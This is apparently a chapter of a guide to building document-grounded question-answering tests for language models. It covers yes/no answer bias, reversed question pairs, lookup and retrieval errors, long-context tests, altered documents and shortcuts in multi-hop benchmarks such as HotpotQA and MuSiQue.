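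A document-grounded test should allow three answers: yes, no and "not stated". If a model is asked whether the *Torun* carries cars, a bare "no" could mean that it found a rule against cars or that it found nothing, and someone planning to bring a car needs to know which. If the three answers are equally common, the correction for guessing uses 1/3 instead of 0.5. A model could still overuse "not stated", so the test also needs the abstention measures used for other unanswerable questions.

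A third answer doesn't help when a text supports both "yes" and "no". Rosenthal and colleagues found that for 16.2% of the 247 shared questions, different annotators marked evidence for opposite answers. One example is "Do you need to say check in chess?" According to the passage, players usually announce check in informal games but rarely in formal competitions. The question writer should specify the kind of game or drop the question.

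### Models that lean towards one answer

A model may have an answer bias, a tendency to say yes or to say no whatever the content, even when the text settles the question. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. He gave five models legal texts with questions that named two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". He then reworded each as a yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" If the wording made no difference, the models would answer "no" as often as they had answered "void".

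In English, all five models chose the second answer more often when the questions were reworded as yes/no questions. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama 3.3 70B to 203% for Mistral Small. GPT-4o chose the second answer 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the original wording, and said "no" 2,145 times in the yes/no wording. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In Polish, the change ranged from a 29% decrease to a 536% increase.

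Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", even when it signals agreement. His counts support this for ordinary yes/no questions, but not for questions worded "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Here "no" corresponds to "valid", the first option in the original wording. Mistral Small chose the first option 2,704 times in the original wording, but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 734 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their original choices would predict. Braun's percentages for this wording don't show the drop because they compare "no" with the opposite option, "void". A tendency to reject the claim fits the results for both wordings better than a preference for the word "no".

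More "no" answers can raise or lower accuracy without any change in how well a model reads. In Braun's English tasks, the yes/no wording increased Gemma 2's correct "no" answers by 117% and its wrong ones by 330%. If a company uses a model to find a certain kind of clause in contracts, each wrong "no" is a missed clause, so the company should look at wrong "no" and wrong "yes" answers separately.

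Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, built this separation into their score. They gave 29 models short inferences about probability. In a typical one, the premise is that somebody must be at a party, and the question is whether that person will probably be there. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and questions whose right answer is no, and took the worse of the two:

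score = min(accuracy on yes-correct questions, accuracy on no-correct questions)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, one that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The table shows six of the 29. A positive bias means higher accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes than on those whose correct answer is no. The last column leaves out negated questions.

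| Model | Overall accuracy | Bias | Worse of the two | Worse of the two, no negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.818 | −0.20 | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.751 | +0.10 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.756 | −0.25 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.656 | −0.34 | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.556 | +0.73 | 0.218 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.548 | +0.84 | 0.095 | 0.030 |

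The direction of the bias varied by model. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to almost every question, which isn't apparent from its overall accuracy of 55%. For some of the strongest models, much of the low score came from negated questions. With those excluded, Gemma 4 31B was nearly perfect, but still only ten of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

Accuracy also depended on the form of the negation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Test writers should avoid the second wording because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so some of the "yes" answers counted as errors may reflect a reasonable reading of the question.

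These experiments used premises of only a sentence or two, and Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Their results therefore don't predict how a current model will do with a whole contract and time to reason. They do show that a respectable overall accuracy can hide a strong bias.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports a more uniform direction of bias. On plainly worded questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", though by different amounts, and negative questions reversed the direction in 19 of 48 cases. Because the results are so mixed, a tester can't simply subtract a standard bias from every model's score.

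Ordinary yes/no questions also make it hard to find the cause of a bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a one-word reply combines a verdict on the claim, a choice between two words and a choice between two positions in the prompt, and it varies the three separately for ten leading models. The form of the bias differed between models there too, though the questions were about moral dilemmas, not documents.

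### Asking each question in both directions

The first remedy is to balance the questions so that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. This lowers the score of a model that always answers "yes" from 62% to 50%, which is still too high for a model that ignores the document. The next step is to ask each question in two opposite forms, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with "no", and give credit only when both answers are right.

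| Question | Reversed question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Halden route carry more passengers in 2025 than in 2024? Yes. | Did the Halden route carry fewer passengers in 2025 than in 2024? No. | Both passenger figures in the annual report |
| Is the *Torun* older than the *Sella*? No. | Is the *Torun* newer than the *Sella*? Yes. | Both years in the fleet register |
| Do the *Torun*'s slides need inspection every six months? No. | Do the *Torun*'s slides need inspection once a year? Yes. | The year in the register and the rule in the safety notice |

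The reversed questions replace a word or phrase with its opposite, which avoids the trouble with "not". The writer has to check that exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes". If passenger numbers had stayed the same, the correct answer to both the "more" and "fewer" questions would be "no", and a model that always answers "no" would pass. The two questions should also go to the model in separate conversations, so that it can't give the opposite of its previous answer.

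The effect is easiest to see with invented models that have simple habits:

| Habit | Accuracy when 62% of answers are "yes" | Accuracy on balanced questions | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for every question | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses the underlying fact, then answers both questions consistently | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 70% of the facts and says yes to everything else | 89% | 85% | 70% |

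Always answering "yes" scores 62% on a set like BoolQ, but it scores zero on paired questions when both answers must be correct, because one question in each pair needs a "no". A model that knows 70% of the facts gets exactly 70% of the pairs right, while its accuracy on individual questions is much higher.

A model can still pass a pair by guessing. If it guesses whether passenger numbers rose and then answers both questions consistently, it will pass half the time. A model that assumes ferry traffic grows every year will pass the first pair without using the report.

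The last requirement is therefore a supporting passage. For the first pair, the model must point to the passenger figures for both years, not just 2025. This requirement catches a model that can't find any support, but it doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the passage, since the model may have answered first and looked for support afterwards. A "not stated" answer has no passage to cite, so the tester has to check it against the documents.

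When scoring cited evidence, it is fairer to accept any passage that settles the question than to require one particular sentence, because several sentences may support the same answer. Rosenthal and colleagues' annotators often marked different sentences as evidence for the same BoolQ question. The researchers also trained a model to pick out evidence and asked three people to rate its choices. For BoolQ questions, 46% of the choices were at least weakly relevant but not marked by the annotators, and another 38% were relevant and marked. Requiring a match with the annotators' marks would have rejected more than half of the relevant choices. Checking whether a passage settles the question does take more work than comparing one-word answers, though.

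The same approach works for the yes/no comparison questions in multi-hop tests such as HotpotQA. If an existing test has no reversed questions, computing the worse-of-two score takes less work than writing them. Suppose 62 of 100 answers are "yes", and a model gets 60 of those right but only 19 of the 38 whose answer is "no". Its accuracy is 79%, but its worse-of-two score is 0.5, no better than random guessing.

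A tester can also avoid "yes" and "no" by asking, "Did passenger numbers rise or fall?" A model may then favour an option because of its position in the question. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, this preference was about as strong in negative questions as in plain ones. The tester should therefore put "rise" first in half of the questions and "fall" first in the other half.

Reversed pairs double the number of questions a model has to answer, but not the amount of independent evidence. When calculating a margin of error, the tester should count 100 pairs as 100 results, not 200.

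## Single-fact questions

A model that guesses gets about half of all yes/no questions right, but it will almost never correctly guess how many passengers the Halden route carried in 2025. A wrong number is also more informative than a wrong "no" because it often shows where the model got the number.

To answer this question, a system has to find the annual report, pick the figure for 2025, and prefer it to anything the model remembers from training. Suppose the ferry company also has a report on its Marsund route, and newspapers printed an early estimate for the Halden route before the annual report came out. Each error then produces a different number:

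| Wrong answer | Where the number comes from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 295,000 | The Marsund report's figure for 2025 | Wrong passage |
| 380,000 | The annual report's figure for 2024 | Right passage, neighbouring value |
| 402,000 | The newspapers' estimate, which the model saw in training | Remembered value |

This only works if the numbers differ, so the question writer should check that no two likely errors lead to the same answer. An outdated figure may come from the model's memory or, if the collection includes one of the newspaper articles, from the search results. The tester can find out by looking for 402,000 in the text the model received.

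A model can also use the wrong passage after a successful search. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, asked GPT-4o when Mozart performed the *Turkish March*. One passage dated Mozart's performance to 9 November 1786, another dated a performance by the singer Bobby McFerrin to 7 October 1783, and the model gave McFerrin's date. (McFerrin was born in 1950. The researchers deliberately change values in their passages, for reasons that have to do with memory.)

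Such mistakes become more common when the distractors resemble the gold passage. Tan and colleagues kept the number of distractors at five and varied their subject. When all five were on unrelated subjects, the small model Qwen2.5 7B answered 95.3% of the Chinese lookup questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.8% when three covered closely related subjects and one gave general information about the wider topic. The accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5 72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%. A test with randomly chosen distractors can therefore make a small model look almost as good as a large one. For the Halden question, better distractors would be the Marsund report and a passage with the company's total for all routes.

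Some wrong answers are only imprecise. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models often shortened a full date to the month and year, while smaller models copied the whole date word for word and scored better. If the day matters, the question should ask for it.

### How wording affects the search

Fensore and colleagues used their HieraRAG framework for a separate experiment on question wording. They generated 1,000 questions in four groups, based on whether the vocabulary was similar to or distant from the document's and whether the content was simple or complex.

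| Vocabulary | Content | Questions | Search precision | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Simple | 252 | 0.547 | 0.637 |
| Similar | Complex | 265 | 0.566 | 0.672 |
| Distant | Simple | 265 | 0.237 | 0.578 |
| Distant | Complex | 218 | 0.164 | 0.578 |

With one source document per question, a search scores 1 on the precision measure for ranking that document first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and 0 for anything outside the top ten. The average score fell from 0.557 to 0.201 when the questions used vocabulary distant from the document's. Among those questions, complexity made no difference to the answers, which Fensore and colleagues attribute to the search having already failed.

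Complexity changed the answer score by 0.035 with similar vocabulary and not at all with distant vocabulary. These figures fit their explanation better than their description of the two effects as additive, which would mean that complexity has the same effect with either vocabulary.

The answer score fell only from 0.655 to 0.578, while search performance collapsed. The number of correct answers may have fallen much further than the score, because a wrong reply on the right topic can still resemble the reference answer.

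The keyword search engine in this experiment depends on shared words more than most search engines do. Engines that compare meanings should handle differences in wording better, but they can also favour literal matches. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested several such engines on pairs of documents that differed in one respect. When a question asked for the birth date of "Seyhun", the engines tended to rank a document with that spelling above one with "Houshang Seyhoun", although both gave the date. They also favoured documents that were short, repeated the name or mentioned the fact early.

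The researchers then combined these features in documents that lacked the answer. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title several times without naming the publisher, and the other named the publisher in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best engines chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. These engines are several years old, and newer ones may do better. A tester can easily check by writing similar distractors.

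Sometimes the missing word is the name of the document. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes questions that identify a scientific paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title, but a typical paragraph from that paper contains neither. Adding each paper's title to all its paragraphs in the search index raised the share of questions with all the needed evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%. On the answerable questions, GPT-5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ferry company would have the same problem if its annual report named the Halden route only in a heading and the paragraph below it said only that passenger numbers had reached 410,000.

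### Writing questions in different words

People who write questions with the passage in front of them tend to reuse its words. One way to prevent this is to give the writer only the fact, in a note such as "*Sella*, construction, 2011", and keep the passage hidden. The results might look like this:

| Fact in the documents | Question in the document's words | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| The *Sella*'s year of construction is 2011. | What is the *Sella*'s year of construction? | When did the shipyard finish the *Sella*? |
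| The Halden route had 410,000 passengers in 2025. | How many passengers did the Halden route have in 2025? | How many people took the Halden ferry in 2025? |
| Evacuation slides on ships built before 2015 need inspection every six months. | How often do evacuation slides on ships built before 2015 need inspection? | How often must the crew check the escape chutes on ships that predate 2015? |

Names and dates usually have to stay in the question. Replacing "the *Sella*" with "the Halden route's ship" would turn a lookup into a multi-hop question, and replacing "2025" with "last year" would make the answer depend on when somebody runs the test.

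Rewording can also change the meaning. The third example assumes the crew does the inspection, which may not be in the safety notice, so "How often must somebody check" would be safer. A second person should answer every reworded question from the passage and confirm the answer hasn't changed. It also helps to count the words that the question and passage share, leaving out names, numbers and words such as "the" and "of". A high count means the question needs another revision.

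Keeping both versions of each question lets the tester measure how much a system relies on shared words. If it answers 92% of the copied questions and 75% of the reworded ones correctly, rewording lowers its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The number of reworded questions needed in the final test depends on the users. Staff who know the fleet register will ask for the "year of construction", but passengers probably won't.

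### Finding a fact in a long text

The usual test of lookups in a long document is the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides a sentence in unrelated text and asks about it. Recent models score near the maximum on the plain version, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), but they still rely heavily on matching words in the question to words in the text.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the hidden sentence, so the model gets little help from matching words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on 32,000-token texts. *Beyond Reward Engineering* applies the same idea to training data, with questions that refer to the subject by a broader or narrower term, such as "dog" when the text mentions a dachshund. The text also contains similar statements that the model has to reject.

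In October 2026, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reported results for newer models on texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. One hidden sentence says that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years. The direct question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the indirect question is who cannot eat brandade, which also requires knowing that brandade contains fish. The table gives the number of right answers out of 16.

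| Model | Direct, 10,000 characters | Direct, 1 million | Indirect, 10,000 characters | Indirect, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Differences of one or two answers mean little with only 16 attempts, but GLM-5.2's decline is too large to ignore. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could not accept a million characters, fell from 16 correct answers to 9 on direct questions at 700,000 characters. Gemini 3 Flash missed five indirect questions even in the short text, so length can't explain those errors. Questions that require outside knowledge therefore need to be tested on a short text as well.

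GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, so direct lookups in texts of this length are unlikely to distinguish between the leading models of late 2026. Such lookups can still distinguish between cheaper models, which many companies use for routine document work.

The required answer format also affects scores, so they are comparable only if every model gets the same instructions. When the models also had to cite the lines that supported their answers, Gemini 3 Flash went from 11 to 16 correct answers on indirect questions at 500,000 characters, while GPT-4o went from 16 to 12 on direct questions at 10,000 characters.

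Indirect questions are also harder for a search engine. The search had to return more than 202,000 characters of a million-character text to guarantee that it included the evidence, far more than for direct questions.

#### Where the fact stands in the text

Earlier models often found facts at the beginning and end of a long text but missed those in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), large models reading natural text usually do best near the end, where the question is. The paper measures this with a single number:

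recency gap = recall near the question − recall at the opening

If a model finds 95% of the facts near the question and 80% of those at the opening, the gap is 15 percentage points. But a model that finds 90% at both ends and 60% in the middle has a gap of zero, so a tester should also measure the middle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* placed the hidden sentence at the beginning, a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through, or at the end. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 16 direct questions correctly at a million characters, so neither showed a weak position at that length.

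Position seems to matter less when a search engine supplies the passages. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that for more than 60% of questions, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage. A favourable position helps a distracting passage as much as it helps the passage containing the answer, so position had only a marginal effect overall. Arranging the passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them. A tester can therefore shuffle retrieved passages, but should place facts at several depths when testing with long documents.

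### When the model already knows the answer

The no-document condition shows which single-fact questions a model can answer without reading. Suppose a model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly with the documents and 40 without them. If those 40 are among the 88, only the other 60 questions test its reading, and it gets 48 of them right, or 80%.

The instructions for the run without documents should ask for a best guess, since a cautious model may decline to answer questions it could get right. Models also differ in what they know, so if the tester removes 40 questions for one model and 10 for another, their scores will come from different sets of questions. For a fair comparison, the tester should keep only the questions that no model answered correctly without documents.

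Another remedy is to use documents that the models haven't seen. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has 48,322 questions generated from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Recent documents lose this advantage when developers train new models on later data. Obscure facts have the same weakness, as Tan and colleagues point out, because newer models learn from more of the web. Private documents stay unseen for longer, but other researchers can't check a test that its owner keeps secret.

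#### Changing the facts

A tester can also change the document, for example by raising the annual report's passenger count for the Halden route from 410,000 to 530,000. If the model still answers 410,000, the answer must have come from memory, and if it answers 530,000, it has used the report. One altered version can still mislead, since a model may pick the right number by luck when the passage contains only a few numbers.

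Tan and colleagues address this with several versions of each question in their Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark. Each question starts with a fact made up of a subject, a property and a value, such as the date of a performance. A language model writes a passage about the subject, with a placeholder where the value belongs and other true facts around it. A program then fills the placeholder with different values of the same type and changes the answer key to match. The main experiment used three versions of each question and averaged their scores. A model that always answers from memory can get at most one version right.

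The test has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese items, covering lookups as well as questions that require combining facts or reasoning. Up to nine distractors accompany the gold passages: four on unrelated subjects, four on close relatives of the subject and one on the wider topic. These are some of the lookup scores:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2% | 97.6% |
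| Qwen3 235B, with step-by-step reasoning | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, without it | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 92.2% |

These models are no longer the latest, and even the best of them made some mistakes on altered lookups. The scores don't separate errors caused by reliance on memory from other errors, such as shortened dates or confusion with a distractor.

Qwen2.5 models of every size answered about 30% of items across the whole test correctly for some of the three values but not all. With only one version per item, chance would have decided whether each of these items counted as right. A stricter tester can give credit only when all three answers are right, much like requiring both answers to be right in a reversed yes/no pair.

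#### Does an altered document test obedience?

If the true figure is 410,000, a model that answers 530,000 has repeated something false, and a test that rewards this answer may favour models that accept whatever is in the text. Other tests reward the opposite. In the 2023 test by Chen and colleagues, a model is supposed to detect errors planted in the documents. Zeng and colleagues count a model as robust only if it keeps giving a correct answer from memory when the retrieved text is wrong. A model that favours its memory over the text could do well on both tests and badly on the placeholder test.

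The better behaviour depends on the document's authority. The ferry company sets its own fares, so its current price list should override any fare that a model remembers. A web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia should not override what the model remembers. The objection is therefore strong when a tester contradicts a settled fact, and much weaker when the altered value could easily have been true. Passenger numbers, prices and inspection dates are good values to alter. A passage that places a Bobby McFerrin concert in the eighteenth century makes a bad test, because an attentive reader has good reason to distrust it.

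Clear instructions also help, but one comparison suggests that some models have trouble following a text they have reason to disbelieve, even when told to. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tested models instructed to answer only from the text, using both true statements and false ones, such as that black coffee contains milk. With the false statements, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed accurate but cited the right evidence less often. Each question needed two statements from the text, so it was harder than a single-fact question.

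For a lookup test, the question can name the source, as in "According to the annual report, how many passengers did the Halden route carry in 2025?" The scoring should then accept "530,000, though other sources give 410,000", which reports the document's figure correctly and warns the user about the discrepancy. Testing whether a model notices false statements requires separate questions with their own score.

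In a related case, the document doesn't contain the answer. Zeng and colleagues create such documents by deleting the answer from the gold passage, and they give credit when a model answers correctly from memory. In a document-grounded test, the same reply would be a false commitment because the document doesn't support it.

### Why lookups still belong in a test

Strong models answer nearly all single-fact questions correctly once they have the right passage, so these questions do little to rank the models. For the same reason, the questions are a good test of the search. Suppose a model answers 98% of them correctly when it receives the gold passage and 74% when it depends on the search engine. If it never answers correctly without the passage, the search must have found the passage for about 74/98, or 76%, of the questions. With harder questions, it would be less clear whether the search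 or the model had failed.

This check is worth repeating as a collection grows. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) tested searches of collections from 64,000 to 326 million tokens and found that the evidence became harder to find as more similar material surrounded it. A search that works for the ferry company's three documents may fail after the company adds 20 years of annual reports, each with a passenger figure for the Halden route.

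Lookups also provide a baseline for harder questions. The multi-hop question about evacuation slides depends on three facts, and each can have its own lookup:

- Which ship serves the Halden route? The *Sella*.
- What year does the *Sella* date from? 2011.
- How often do evacuation slides need inspection on ships built before 2015? Every six months.

If a model gets a single-fact question wrong, its failure on a multi-hop question that needs that fact may have nothing to do with combining facts. Suppose the model answers 95% of single-fact questions correctly and its errors are independent. For a multi-hop question that needs three facts, it should get all three right about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). If it scores only 60% on such questions, most of the loss comes from something other than the individual lookups.

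## Multi-hop questions

A model can answer every lookup correctly and still fail a multi-hop question because it doesn't connect the facts. It can also get a multi-hop question right while missing some of the facts, if it can work out the answer from the wording or the choice of documents. Researchers have found such shortcuts in several well-known multi-hop tests, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can connect facts unless the tester has ruled out shortcuts.

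### Bridge, comparison and intersection questions

The steps of a bridge question depend on one another, unlike those of a comparison question or an intersection question such as "Which ship serves the Halden route and dates from before 2015?" Yang and colleagues classified samples of HotpotQA by hand and found that about 42% of the questions were standard bridges and about 15% were intersections.

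The form of a multi-hop question determines how a system can search. "Is the *Torun* newer than the *Sella*?" names both ships, so the system can look up both at once. To answer the question about how often the evacuation slides on the Halden route's ship need inspection, the system has to search the annual report first, then the fleet register, then the safety notice.

A search for the question's words can find the report, which mentions the Halden route, and the notice, which mentions evacuation slides. The register mentions neither, so the system has to get the ship's name from the report and then search again for "*Sella*". With only three documents, the first search may return all of them anyway, but in a collection of thousands it would probably miss the register.

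In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) give the example of a HotpotQA question about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reserve protects bonobos, and the article on bonobos gives the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee". But the question never mentions bonobos, so a keyword search failed to connect the two.

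Test designers can use this kind of failure to filter questions. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) extends two older datasets to chains of up to five steps. It drops any bridge question whose last gold passage is among the first ten results of a keyword search for the question, so a single keyword search is never enough for those that remain.

Without such a filter, the label "multi-hop" can be misleading. *PRISM* (2026) examined 50 of the 282 multi-hop questions in LoCoMo, a test about long conversations. For 36 of the 50, a search using only the question could find all the evidence. The paper estimates that only about 17 of the 282 need a bridge.

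Comparison questions can also require fewer documents than they seem to. Yang and colleagues point out that the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" Answering whether the two bands are from the same country requires both articles. A comparison can also contain bridges. To find out whether the Halden route's ship is older than the Marsund route's, a system can work on the two routes in parallel, but it has to identify each ship before it can look up the year the ship was built.

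### Why skipping steps can pay

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a short calculation. If a model gets each of k independent steps right with probability p, its chance of getting them all right is at most p^k. If it instead skips to the last step and answers without the earlier results, its chance of being right is r, however long the chain is.

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the two routes compare as follows:

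| Steps | Full chain | Last step only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.8 |

Suppose a model works through all k steps of a multi-hop question and gets each one right independently with probability p. It then answers the whole question correctly with probability p^k. A model that skips to the last step answers correctly with some probability r. With three steps, the model that skips can score higher, and adding steps widens the gap because p^k falls while r stays the same. Longer chains therefore don't automatically make a better test. The designer has to make the last step hard enough to answer on its own that r falls below p^k.

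A more reliable model, with p = 0.98, completes the full three-step chain 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the shortcut. But a single right answer still doesn't show which route the model took.

The ferry question has this weakness because its last step has only two candidate answers. The safety notice gives two intervals, every six months and once a year, so a model that reads nothing else and guesses will be right half the time. A model that always picks the first interval in the notice will be right every time. One remedy is to give the notice five intervals for five age groups, which would lower the accuracy of random guessing to 20%. Another is to ask the same question about the Marsund route. If the *Torun* serves that route, the right answer is once a year, and a model that always picks the same interval can't get both questions right.

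### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

The first strong evidence that models were taking shortcuts came from HotpotQA. Min and colleagues built a model that read only one paragraph at a time, so it could not connect two. For each paragraph, the model proposed an answer and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. Its final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest probability.

This model scored 67 F1, while the best systems of the time scored just under 70. F1 compares the words of an answer with those of the answer key:

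F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that the model gave. If the key is "Thom Yorke" and the model answers "Yorke", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a 100-point scale.

People also did nearly as well with half the evidence. On a sample of 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82 without one of the two gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them and found that only 27 required both steps.

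| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps needed | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? The paragraphs mention several universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the paragraphs held such a position. |
| Redundant condition | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had only one founder. |
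| Single step | 8% | When did the band Poison release a certain album? One sentence has everything needed. |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Weak distractors are easier to fix than redundant conditions, because the question itself may be sound. Wikipedia covers many actresses who held government positions, so answering the Corliss Archer question could require both steps if the search covered the full collection. No choice of distractors would make the Kaiser Ventures question require both steps.

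Comparison questions held up better. On those that clearly needed both facts, the one-paragraph model did little better than chance.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that 26 of 50 sampled bridge questions could be answered with a word-matching shortcut. One question was which title Kasper Schmeichel's father received in a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, a football organisation. Only one paragraph mentioned such a vote, so a model could find the answer without knowing who the father was. The researchers blocked the shortcut by adding a false paragraph in which somebody else becomes "World's Best Defender". When they added similar paragraphs throughout the test, the share of questions that a standard model answered exactly right fell from 42.3% to 26.7%.

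Blocking one shortcut may just lead a model to learn another. After training on the false paragraphs, the same model recovered to 37.7%. Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery with distractors they chose to fool their one-paragraph model. Its score fell from 67 to 47 F1, then rose to 60 after retraining, even though it still could not connect paragraphs.

### A probe for disconnected reasoning

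A model that reads one paragraph at a time proves that shortcuts exist, but it leaves open how much other models benefit from them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, developed a probe to measure this. They define disconnected reasoning as reaching the answer without using one gold fact to select or interpret another. For a question with two gold facts, the probe works like this:

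1. Remove the first fact and let the model answer from the remaining text.
2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and let the model answer again.
3. Keep the answer in which the model has more confidence, and score it.

The model never sees the two facts together. If the answer it keeps is right, it could have reached that answer without connecting them.

When a question depends on more than two facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups. For n facts there are 2^(n−1) − 1 divisions, and the model counts as having a shortcut if any of them produces the right answer. The ferry question has three facts, so there are three divisions. One of them separates the fleet register from the report and the safety notice. A model given only the report and the notice may confidently answer "every six months", and the probe will correctly identify the shortcut.

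XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but when tested with the probe, disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler, older model had about the same number of points left over, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from better use of shortcuts.

A model that recalls one of the missing facts may connect it with the text correctly, but the probe still counts the result as disconnected. This unfairness is a bigger concern with current models, which can recall far more of Wikipedia than XLNet could.

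Trivedi and colleagues also propose a stricter test. The model receives each question with all its gold facts and again with some missing, and it gets credit for an answer only if it also identifies which versions are missing facts. On HotpotQA, this reduced the score a model could get through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7 F1.

### How MuSiQue filters out shortcuts

The same four researchers then built MuSiQue, a dataset that tries to exclude shortcuts from the start. They assembled its questions from existing single-hop ones:

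1. They took single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia. They dropped any that five trained models all got completely wrong, since these were probably labelling errors.
2. They paired questions so that the answer to the first appears in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and the second question is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
3. They tested both halves with trained models. The first question had to be hard to answer without its passage. The second had to be hard to answer with the linking name blanked out, as in "Who succeeded ___?", even when the model had the right passage among nine distractors.
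4. They joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps.
5. They divided the questions so that no sub-question, intermediate answer or gold passage from the training set appears in the test set.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from the gold passages of other single-hop questions, so a model couldn't recognise a gold passage by its general character.
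7. Crowdworkers turned each chain into one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
8. They made an unanswerable twin of each question by removing every paragraph that contains one of the needed answers.

The filter in step 3 removed about three quarters of the candidates for the second question, which shows how often a question can be answered without the link it is supposed to require. The finished dataset has 24,814 answerable questions.

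Trivedi and colleagues measured what these steps achieved with a model that sees only one paragraph. A lower score means fewer shortcuts.

| Dataset | One-paragraph model, F1 |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar dataset built from fixed rules | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 |
| MuSiQue with distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 |
| MuSiQue without the filter in step 3 | 59.2 |
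| MuSiQue with a random division in step 5 | 85.1 |

The careful division in step 5 made the largest difference, but it mainly matters for models trained on the dataset. The filter and the choice of distractors are more useful to a company writing its own test for a general-purpose model.

Scores by chain length also fit the arithmetic. A system that broke each question into sub-questions and answered them in order scored 57.9 F1 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step ones and 28.1 on four-step ones. A model that read everything at once scored near 42 at every length. A shortcut would produce scores that don't fall as chains get longer, but this comparison alone doesn't prove that the second model used one.

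The filter can only exclude shortcuts that the models of 2021 could use. A newer model may have memorized the missing name, or may use a clue that those models did not.

### Questions that go beyond the collection

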